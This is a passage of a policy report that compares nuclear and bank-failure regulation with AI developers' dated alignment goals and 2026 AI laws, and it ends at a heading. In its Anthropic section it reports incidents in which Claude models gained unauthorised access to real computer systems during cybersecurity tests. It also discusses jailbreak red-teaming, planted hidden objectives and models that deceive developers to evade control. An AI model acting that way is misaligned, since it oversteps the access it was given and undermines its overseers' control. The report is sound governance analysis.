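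Utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed about safety but upheld California's law because it accepted that the state was acting for economic reasons. A plant with no way to dispose of its waste might have to close early and leave the state short of power.

California's nuclear ban remains in force after two attempts to loosen it in 2026. A bill to exempt small reactors failed on 2 February, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305*. A broader bill, AB 2647, would have exempted reactor designs licensed by the federal government since 2005. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) attributed the new interest in nuclear power partly to AI's demand for electricity. Opponents declared AB 2647 defeated in April, according to Davis Vanguard (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers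 backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported in May that legislators had turned the bill into a study.

The law has prevented new reactors from adding to California's waste, but it has done little to produce a disposal technology. The federal government is responsible for disposal, and it lost very little when California stopped building reactors. If AI development were halted until alignment is solved, the companies best placed to do the research would themselves lose from the delay. They would therefore have a much stronger incentive to solve alignment, and also to argue that they had already solved it.

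The NRC's reporting duty worked better where the agency and plant owners could fix the problem themselves. Owners eventually installed backups for the shutdown system, but they had little reason to hurry because they could keep running their plants in the meantime. An AI regulator could require written justifications like River Bend's and grant permission that expires, as the EU's conditional drug approvals do. The permission would end on the date by which the developer had predicted a solution.

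## Bank failure plans that supervisors must find credible

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, nobody had worked out how to wind it down. It had organised its thousands of legal entities by product, so their assets were mixed together, and it kept its records in 2,700 software applications. The filing also let trading partners cancel more than 900,000 derivatives, contracts whose value depends on things such as interest rates. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Resolution Plans* (2016) that the crisis then deepened and the US government spent tens of billions of dollars supporting a few other large financial companies because it feared the effects of their bankruptcies.

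Congress wanted large banks to be able to fail without chaos or a public rescue. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to file resolution plans, usually called living wills, which explain how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without serious damage to the economy. The Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, must review each plan. They can reject a plan if they agree that it is "not credible", but the act gives no direction on how to decide this.

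A bank's failure plan can be fully tested only if the bank fails, so supervisors cannot wait for a final trial as drug regulators do. They read and judge the plan, tell the bank what to fix, and judge it again in the next round.

### How the cycle works

Each plan has a public section and a confidential one. In the confidential section, the bank explains its strategy, its assumptions, the obstacles it sees and what it has done about them. The agencies review the plan separately. In each agency, some teams study one bank while others compare all the banks on one issue, such as cash. The agencies then reconcile their findings and send the bank a joint letter.

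In the letter, the agencies classify any serious weakness as a "deficiency" or a "shortcoming." The federal regulation *Review of resolution plans; resubmission of deficient resolution plans* (eCFR) defines a deficiency as a weakness that could undermine the feasibility of the plan. A shortcoming only raises questions about feasibility. It carries no immediate penalty, but the agencies may reclassify it as a deficiency if the bank has not dealt with it by the next plan.

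A deficiency starts a sequence that eCFR's *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan* completes:

1. The bank has 90 days to submit a revised plan, unless the agencies set a different period.
2. If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies may make the bank hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities.
3. If the bank still has not repaired the plan two years later, they may order it to sell businesses.

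Both agencies must agree at every step, and when they grade a weakness differently, the milder grade applies. This protects banks from one overzealous agency, but it also lets the more lenient agency decide the outcome. Officials "may" impose sanctions but are not required to, and they can extend the deadlines.

### The findings since 2014

Banks filed their first plans in 2012. These are some of the main rounds since then.

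| Findings announced | Plans reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 11 US and foreign banks | Shortcomings at all 11, which the FDIC alone judged not credible |
| April 2016 | 8 largest US banks | Five failed jointly, and one agency but not the other failed two more |
| December 2016 | Repairs by the five | Four passed, and Wells Fargo faced restrictions |
| November 2022 | 8 largest US banks | A shortcoming at Citigroup |
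| June 2024 | 8 largest US banks | Shortcomings at four |
| May 2026 | 8 largest US banks and 56 foreign ones | No shortcomings or deficiencies |

In 2014 the Federal Reserve and FDIC said that banks' plans made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave in a crisis, and that the banks had failed to make, or sometimes even identify, the changes they needed (*Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers*, 2014). The Federal Reserve (2014) nevertheless declined to join the FDIC in failing the plans. It pointed out that the agencies had not yet given the banks joint guidance on these faults, and had said in 2011 that they did not expect to find the first plans deficient.

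The two agencies instead gave the banks until July 2015 to show "significant progress" on five tasks. These included simplifying their legal structure, ensuring that shared services such as computer systems would keep running, and changing contracts so that trading partners could not cancel them immediately. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* explains that, in the next review, a lack of "demonstrable progress" on a point from the 2014 letters could itself count as a deficiency.

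This comes close to a progress obligation. Supervisors could reject a bank's plan for lack of progress, even though nobody knew whether the finished plan would work. They could do so because they had learned from Lehman's bankruptcy what to look for. Alignment researchers have no failure on that scale to study, so a list of tasks for AI developers would rest more on theory.

The agencies used the power in April 2016. Among other deficiencies, Bank of New York Mellon had made too little progress in applying its own criteria for a simpler structure. JPMorgan Chase had no adequate way of estimating how much cash its subsidiaries would need during a bankruptcy, and no fallback if its plan to shrink its trading business went wrong. Wells Fargo's plan contained errors serious enough to undermine confidence in its preparations. The agencies also found the plans of Bank of America and State Street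 not credible. All five banks had until 1 October to fix their plans.

Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies. It still lacked adequate criteria for simplifying its structure and had not properly identified the services its businesses shared. American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted* reports that the Federal Reserve and FDIC found much of its approach to simplification confined to a few sentences of aspirational guidance. In December 2016, the agencies barred the bank from setting up international bank entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. If its next attempt in March 2017 also failed, they would freeze the size of its non-bank and broker-dealer assets, according to their announcement, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016).

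The bank passed, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April, just over four months after imposing them. This sanction was believable because officials could restrict Wells Fargo's expansion without harming its depositors, unlike a shutdown of the car industry in the 1970s. But Wells Fargo's task was also achievable, since four other banks had just repaired their own plans.

The weaknesses found in 2024 again involved derivatives. Quartz reports that they appeared when the banks had to unwind their derivatives using different inputs and scenarios. JPMorgan could not update some economic conditions when calculating the capital and cash it would need, and Goldman Sachs had not captured the full complexity of its contracts, according to Bloomberg (2024). Bank of America's approach would not have worked for some transactions. Supervisors could change the scenario to learn whether a bank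 was able to carry out its plan or had only prepared a good answer in advance.

The fourth weakness was in Citigroup's plan. The FDIC judged the whole plan not credible, but the Federal Reserve thought the weakness was only a shortcoming, so it counted as a shortcoming. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) adds that an earlier shortcoming, concerning the quality of Citigroup's data in its 2021 plan, was still outstanding.

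### What the banks changed

Most large US banks planned to put only the parent company into bankruptcy. Its shareholders and long-term lenders would absorb the losses while the subsidiaries, which serve customers, stayed open. This plan works only if the parent has enough long-term debt to absorb the losses, gets money to its subsidiaries in time, and files for bankruptcy before the money runs out.

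In their 2015 plans, banks described changes they had made so that they could fail in an orderly way. Of the 11 banks in the first group, at least nine had simplified their structure, for instance by closing entities or leaving lines of business. At least ten had taken steps to keep shared services running, and at least eight had signed an industry agreement that temporarily stops trading partners from cancelling derivatives after a bankruptcy. The parent companies of at least six had stopped issuing short-term debt, limited their derivatives trading or barred subsidiaries from guaranteeing the parent's debts.

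GAO took these counts from the banks' own public plans, and other rules were also pushing banks to make these changes. Still, outsiders can check whether a bank has closed a subsidiary or signed an agreement, so such actions are better evidence than a long description of what the bank would do.

Most of the larger companies and outside experts GAO interviewed thought planning had made banks easier to wind up or could reduce the danger to the financial system. But about half did not expect a failing bank to follow its plan, partly because the cause of a real failure would probably differ from the scenario in the plan. A plan also does not bind a bankruptcy court, and by March 2016 no bank had tested the parent-only strategy in one.

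### Secret criteria

Before April 2016, banks did not know how the agencies decided whether a plan was credible. Nearly all of the eight larger banks that GAO asked about this called the standard subjective. One did not know what the agencies meant by a "rational and less complex legal structure", and another worried about wasting money on an unclear goal. The agencies treated their feedback letters as confidential, so banks could not compare them.

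Officials replied that banks differ, so the same weakness may be serious at one and minor at another. That is a reasonable argument for letting supervisors use judgement, but not for keeping secret how they assess the plans. GAO pointed out that both agencies already publish the manuals they use for ordinary bank examinations.

Slow reviews made the problem worse. The agencies took nine months on average to respond to plans that banks had to file every year. The 11 largest filers submitted their 2014 plans before receiving comments on their 2013 ones.

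The agencies accepted GAO's recommendations. The day after its report appeared, they published their assessment framework, and the Federal Reserve released the letters to the eight US banks. The rules now normally give the agencies up to 12 months to respond, and the largest US banks filed plans in 2021, 2023 and 2025 rather than every year.

### The Credit Suisse test

In December 2022 the Federal Reserve and FDIC found deficiencies in the governance and cash flow forecasting behind Credit Suisse's resolution plan for its American operations. In 2018 they had found only shortcomings. The bank had until May 2023 to fix its governance and until July 2024 to fix its forecasting, according to the agencies' *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022), but it collapsed in March 2023.

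The supervisors had found a weakness relevant to the bank's failure, which came from a loss of cash, but their process was far too slow to help. They were judging a plan from 2021, and the last fix was due about three years later. They also had not predicted the collapse, and their findings covered only the American part of a Swiss bank.

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, was responsible for the plan for the whole group. It intended to wipe out the shareholders, impose losses on bondholders by turning their debt into capital, and reopen the bank under the same parent company. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes how close this came to happening. FINMA began intensive meetings with foreign regulators in the summer of 2022, and clients then withdrew up to 12–15 billion Swiss francs a day in early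 October.

A second run on Credit Suisse began on 15 March 2023. That evening, FINMA and the Swiss central bank stated that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday 19 March, FINMA considered it no longer viable because it was short of cash, although its capital ratios were still above the required level. The authorities had very little time to act, even though the bank had scored well on the standard measures.

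The Swiss authorities did not use the plan. UBS, the other large Swiss bank, took over Credit Suisse with public liquidity support and a government guarantee against part of the losses. Holders of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds lost their money. FINMA said it would have carried out the plan if the banks had not agreed to merge that day.

The Swiss authorities doubted that the plan would end the crisis of confidence. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter also said she was unwilling to let Switzerland experiment by being the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). A government with an untested plan and a willing buyer will probably choose the buyer, which leaves the plan untested for the next government.

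The Board replied that planning had still helped because it gave Switzerland an "executable alternative". FINMA had valued Credit Suisse twice and nearly finished the legal documents. It calculated that the bank would have reopened with top-quality capital worth about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far more than regulators require. Foreign regulators had confirmed they were ready to support the plan.

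These preparations probably improved the government's options, but they do not show that the plan would have worked. The Swiss feared that clients would keep withdrawing their money, and a high capital ratio does not guarantee that withdrawals will stop. The Board also had a stake in whether the plan would have worked, because it had set the international standards for such plans and consulted the authorities involved when writing its report. It found no material obstacles remaining to carrying out the plan, yet it called for more work on the legal problems of imposing losses across borders and on how markets would react.

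Three American regional banks also failed that spring. Together with Credit Suisse, they had more than $1 trillion in assets, according to FSI's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026). The American banks were not among the large global banks that had received the most attention, and supervisors had little planning information about them. For two of the three, officials invoked an emergency exception to stop panic among uninsured depositors from spreading to other banks. Officials most needed the banks to be able to do basic things, such as produce the information a buyer would want and keep key staff.

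### Looser rules after 2025

The United States tightened its rules after these failures, then began to loosen them. The changes mostly concern a second set of plans, which the FDIC requires from individual insured banks so that it can wind them up itself. The FDIC strengthened those requirements in 2024. In April 2025 it waived content that required "speculative analysis" or had little value, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026).

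In June 2026 the FDIC proposed going much further, by cutting more than half of the required content and ending the public section, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*. Banks would file every three years. According to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* (2026), the FDIC would also stop judging whether the plans are credible, give up the enforcement powers attached to that judgement, and check only whether banks had met the filing requirements.

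Seay (2026) reports that the FDIC complains that banks have been writing lengthy narratives instead of supplying key information. The experience of 2023 supports this complaint, but the agency could accept shorter plans and still judge them. A bank could supply every item on a checklist and still be impossible to wind up safely.

The Dodd-Frank plans remain in force, and Freshfields notes that regulators are not revising that regime for now. In May 2026 the regulators found nothing wrong with any of the 64 plans they reviewed and said the derivatives weaknesses from 2023 had been fixed, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, but Not a Lower Bar* calls this a marked departure from past practice, although the agencies had found only one shortcoming at the eight largest US banks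 in November 2022.

The clean result may mean that the banks improved after more than a decade of criticism, or that the supervisors became more lenient. The public cannot easily tell which, because the detailed parts of the plans are confidential. Supervisors could provide better evidence by giving banks unfamiliar scenarios, as in the 2024 findings, and publishing how each bank performed. The same practice would suit graded reviews of AI developers.

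## Public alignment goals at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set themselves dated alignment goals without a law requiring it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, within four years. It disbanded the team responsible after ten months. In February 2026 Anthropic published a list of smaller safety goals, including one on alignment. It retired the alignment goal in October with some of the work unfinished.

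### OpenAI's four-year pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI gave the job to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over the next four years. OpenAI admitted that it might fail and said a solution would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

The team planned to automate its own research. It would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, run it on a huge amount of computing power, and have it work out how to align more capable systems. This only helps if people can trust the automated researcher, so OpenAI described three steps for getting there:

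1. Train it with help from other AI systems, which would assist people in judging work that they could not easily check alone.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious internal workings.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the methods catch them.

The last step, a planted-flaw test, could have made a good milestone if OpenAI had given it a date and a pass mark.

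In December 2023 the team published an experiment that imitated people supervising a model smarter than themselves. A model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, supplied the training labels for GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but worse than it could with correct labels. Outsiders could have measured how much that gap narrowed each year. But OpenAI had announced only the final goal, so nobody could tell whether the result put the team ahead of or behind schedule.

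In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune then reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

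That summer, OpenAI replied in a letter to US senators that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. This is a generous reading of its promise, because the announcement had tied the computing power to aligning superintelligence, while company-wide safety work could include, for example, stopping today's users from misusing ChatGPT.

Outsiders could not settle the argument because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured, how quickly it would release the 20%, or which work counted. Even a promise about inputs is easy to verify only if the developer discloses in advance the total and which work counts.

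The four years end in July 2027. Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, has acknowledged that the problem remains unsolved. Researchers still take the plan to automate alignment research seriously, although Bowkis and colleagues argue that it is harder than people think. OpenAI will have no obligation to anyone if the date passes without a solution.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

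Anthropic instead built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it could not do so in time, it would pause.

The commitment was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency. The policy's second version broadened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who research AI governance at GovAI, were giving their own views.

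On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which contains no general commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- The capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.
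- Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a report by the think tank RAND, which calls the highest standard of protection against theft of a model "currently not possible".

The first reason is the most relevant to regulators. Anthropic chose its own thresholds and had full access to its models, but still could not tell whether some models had crossed them. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to find out, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

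Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these conditions leave out the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with worse safety.

### How the roadmap works

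To make up for some of what it removed, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic hopes the public deadlines will act as a "forcing function" that gets busy departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise put off. It believes the old policy had this effect. To comply with that policy, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons.

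Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the roadmap's goals should be ambitious but achievable, and they are "not hard commitments". Anthropic may change them, but will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it cannot meet them. It must discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. The public sees a redacted version of the roadmap, while full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, see all of it.

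Anthropic also states whether its confidence in reaching each goal is "high" or "moderate". This is useful because readers can later check whether the company achieved the goals it felt sure about, but a regulator could reasonably ask for percentages.

By 19 October 2026, when Anthropic last revised the list, the original goals had fared as follows.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original target | Position on 19 October |
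|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started, and prototypes built by 30 September |
| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Make alignment checks more systematic | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Beat outside participants at breaking its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
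| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Keep and analyse central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Still open |

In May, Anthropic moved the first phase of one security project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. The change may well have been sensible. The rule against easing goals allowed it, since the rule covers only changes that Anthropic makes because it cannot deliver, but a company can nearly always describe a delay as a change of priorities.

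### A goal with a clear comparison

Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In February it set a goal of building an internal method for red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses) that would be at least as good as all the bounty's participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, records that the company had moderate confidence in the goal and called it "a research problem" whose progress might be hard to predict.

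Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with human participants in bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. Both tried to get answers to the same eight forbidden questions past three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, which made 24 comparisons. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

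This is good evidence of progress, because the humans had a financial reason to try hard and Anthropic had chosen them as the benchmark eight months earlier. But Anthropic had not fixed the scoring. The original test was a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic both wrote the comparison and decided that it had passed. The goal also covered chemical weapons, which the published comparison does not mention. Anthropic says it will publish more detail.

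The result also shows that Anthropic has become better at finding holes in its safeguards, but not that the safeguards have fewer holes. A law that used this as a milestone would need a second milestone for closing the holes.

Jailbreaks suit this kind of contest because people can agree on what counts as success, which is getting a dangerous answer past the classifier. A similar contest to find hidden objectives would be possible only if researchers first planted some in a model.

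### The alignment goal

Anthropic's alignment goal concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles the company wants its models to have. The goal was mostly to do what Anthropic already did, but more thoroughly. Anthropic had high confidence in most of the assessments of Claude's behaviour and moderate confidence in the rest.

In July, Anthropic loosened its promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Under the new wording, the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed version, inside the company or outside. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it allows more time for the update whenever training takes a while.

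The deadline was 1 October. Anthropic reported on the four main parts on 19 October.

| What Anthropic planned | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | Tried, then stopped as a routine because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed |
| Assess models' behaviour, including with interpretability (the study of their internal workings) | Done, with interpretability evidence in all recent model reports |
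| Thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned | Done with deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended |

The check in the second row found nothing, which could mean either that the data are clean or that the check does not work. The goal covered only serious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude could detect, so a flaw that Claude overlooked would pass. Anthropic could have tested the check by adding known bad examples to the sample and counting how many it caught, but its update does not mention doing so.

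The company had aimed for interpretability findings that added to what behavioural tests showed. It reported that interpretability methods had become important, but gave no example of something found with these methods that behavioural tests had not shown.

The unfinished part, testing the assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models, matters most because it would show whether the rest of Anthropic's evidence can be trusted. OpenAI planned the same kind of test in 2023.

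All four parts were activities, so Anthropic could have completed every one without its models behaving any better. It had also written down an intended outcome, that Claude should rarely commit serious violations of the Constitution in real use unless someone jailbreaks it. But it called this a long-term goal and gave it no date.

Events in the summer of 2026 showed why the difference matters. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, a month before the deadline, attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without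 their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour. However, the dated goal did not require the behaviour to become less common.

### Candour or a target dropped without penalty

Anthropic said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it reflected "on which goals are most effective for alignment", and promised to publish more of its thinking later. In the meantime, it will keep the public Constitution up to date, which was the easiest of the goal's four parts.

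A sympathetic reader would call this candour. Anthropic had done most of the work and could have declared the goal met, and few outsiders would have known enough to object. Instead, it said publicly that its testing had fallen short and that one of its checks had been useless. Continuing that check just because it was on a list would also have wasted time.

But the company set the goal, judged the result and removed the deadline, and it lost nothing by doing so. It retired the goal 18 days after the deadline had passed. The same update added two dated policy goals and extended the security goal, leaving alignment as the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal.

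Both readings are fair, and they are compatible. Anthropic was honest about a shortfall that had no consequences, and it may have been honest partly because there were none. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, thinks it helps that a Risk Report cannot block a release, because its writers then have less reason to play down what they find.

There is some evidence for Karnofsky's view. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong. The August 2026 report contained a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Developers would probably volunteer less information under a law that attaches penalties to milestones, so someone else would need to gather the evidence.

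Outside scrutiny has been limited so far. METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but redacted nothing.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3, mainly because it dropped the pause. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. They valued the roadmap for making progress easier to judge, but warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" and suggested that it commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals. Writing in early 2026, before any of the October results, they said the value of the change would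 depend on how Anthropic carried it out. The red-teaming goal supports their hope that the roadmap would make progress easier to judge, while the alignment goal supports their worry about Anthropic grading itself.

Mowshowitz was harsher about the policy as a whole, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and decides for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough, so others have to trust the company. The retired goal supports his description, though Anthropic had never claimed that the roadmap was binding.

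The argument continued in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new version among Anthropic's failings. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended it as necessary flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Flexibility is a better reason to replace a badly chosen goal than to have no goal.

Anthropic's October roadmap sets no date for replacing the retired goal. It still lists systematic alignment audits among the things the company expects to have in place by the time AI can fully automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as early as the start of 2027. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is more ambitious. The first of its five headline aims is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", but the report's summary gives no date or test for that aim. The next Risk Report, due by February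 2027 on the company's schedule, will have to discuss the retired goal.

Anthropic has also shown that it can pause releases without having promised to. On 30 November, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop building AI altogether if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Under its current policy, Anthropic would decide for itself when it had reached that point.

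## What AI laws and bills require in 2026

The main AI laws passed by December 2026 require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, do what they have described, and report on it. None requires developers to improve their alignment methods. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, which comes closest to requiring improvement, developers should keep up with the "state of the art" but don't have to advance it.

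| Text | Status | Duty to update or improve | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Review the safety framework yearly and update it "as appropriate" | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but backed by the EU AI Act | Keep the framework "state-of-the-art" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
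| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Review the framework yearly and update it if the developer sees fit | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Company proposal | Publish a risk report every six months | Fines that scale with revenue, and possibly a ban on new releases |
| OpenAI's September 2026 proposals | Company proposal | Evaluate alignment before release | None reported |

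### California and New York

SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

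The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, such as how it sets danger thresholds and how it deals with models that get around oversight inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for the approach. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule applies whether the change strengthens or weakens the framework, so a developer may lower its standards if it explains why.

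Because SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks, a developer could legally bind itself to make progress. If its framework said that its auditors would catch eight of ten planted objectives by the end of 2027, missing that target could be a violation. But the law gives developers good reason to leave such promises out. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the company wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The alignment goal that Anthropic retired in October was voluntary, so dropping it probably broke no law.

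Anthropic praised SB 53 for stopping companies from quietly abandoning practices that responsible labs already followed. That is a gain, since a company under commercial pressure might otherwise stop publishing. But since those labs already followed the practices, the law required little new of the leading companies.

The penalty is small even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, for which the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

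SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover exaggerated claims of alignment progress. However, it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Alignment research is uncertain enough that a developer could often defend an optimistic claim.

Incident reports could show whether alignment failures are becoming rarer, but California will receive few. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that three of the four categories of incident in California's law require physical harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers to subvert controls, but only where this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer cannot judge with confidence. Developers must also give state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but LawAI notes that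 a company can limit what officials learn by assessing those risks less thoroughly. An executive order calls for state officials to recommend amendments, including a broader definition of incidents.

After amendments, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office to oversee them. A third state, Illinois, has passed a similar law, SB 315.

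### Europe's "state of the art" duty

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can choose to show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and other companies have signed. LawAI reports that the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code.

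The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to adopting a state-of-the-art safety framework. They must reassess it at least every 12 months after a model reaches the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate, and update it to keep it state of the art. Their model evaluations must also be state of the art. The Code should encourage companies to advance the state of the art in safety, according to an introductory principle, but this principle is not one of the commitments.

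European fines could be far larger than California's. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for breaching the AI Act. Enforcement may be weak, though, because it depends on a team of 36 people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. LawAI says it is unclear how far the act applies to models that a company uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones.

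A state-of-the-art duty could become an obligation to show progress if a regulator tied it to a measured result. Suppose one developer's auditors catch eight of ten planted objectives and its rivals' auditors catch five. The regulator could give the rivals a year to reach eight. If the leader then reached nine, the standard would rise to nine.

However, the leader would never have to improve, and if it stopped at eight of ten, nobody else would have to do better. The standard could even fall if hidden objectives became harder to detect in the next generation of models. The best available method might then catch only three of ten, and a company using it would still be at the state of the art.

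American car emission rules had much the same weakness before 1970, when they required only what existing technology could achieve. The Code partly avoids this problem because it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond industry's best practice. Academics and independent researchers can therefore raise the standard even if companies do not, but only if they have enough access to advanced models to develop better methods.

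*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), offers a more complete remedy. A federal regulator would set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle, but could never lower them. What companies have shown to be feasible "informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could demand more than any company had yet achieved.

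ARI would allow technical requirements to loosen as safety science advances, as long as the public's safety margin never shrinks. This comes close to a progress obligation, because keeping the same margin while models become more dangerous would require better safeguards. But the regulator would have to measure the margin, and nobody can yet do that for hidden objectives. ARI's plan also would not require the regulator to raise the standard if research stalls.

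### The FRONTIER Act

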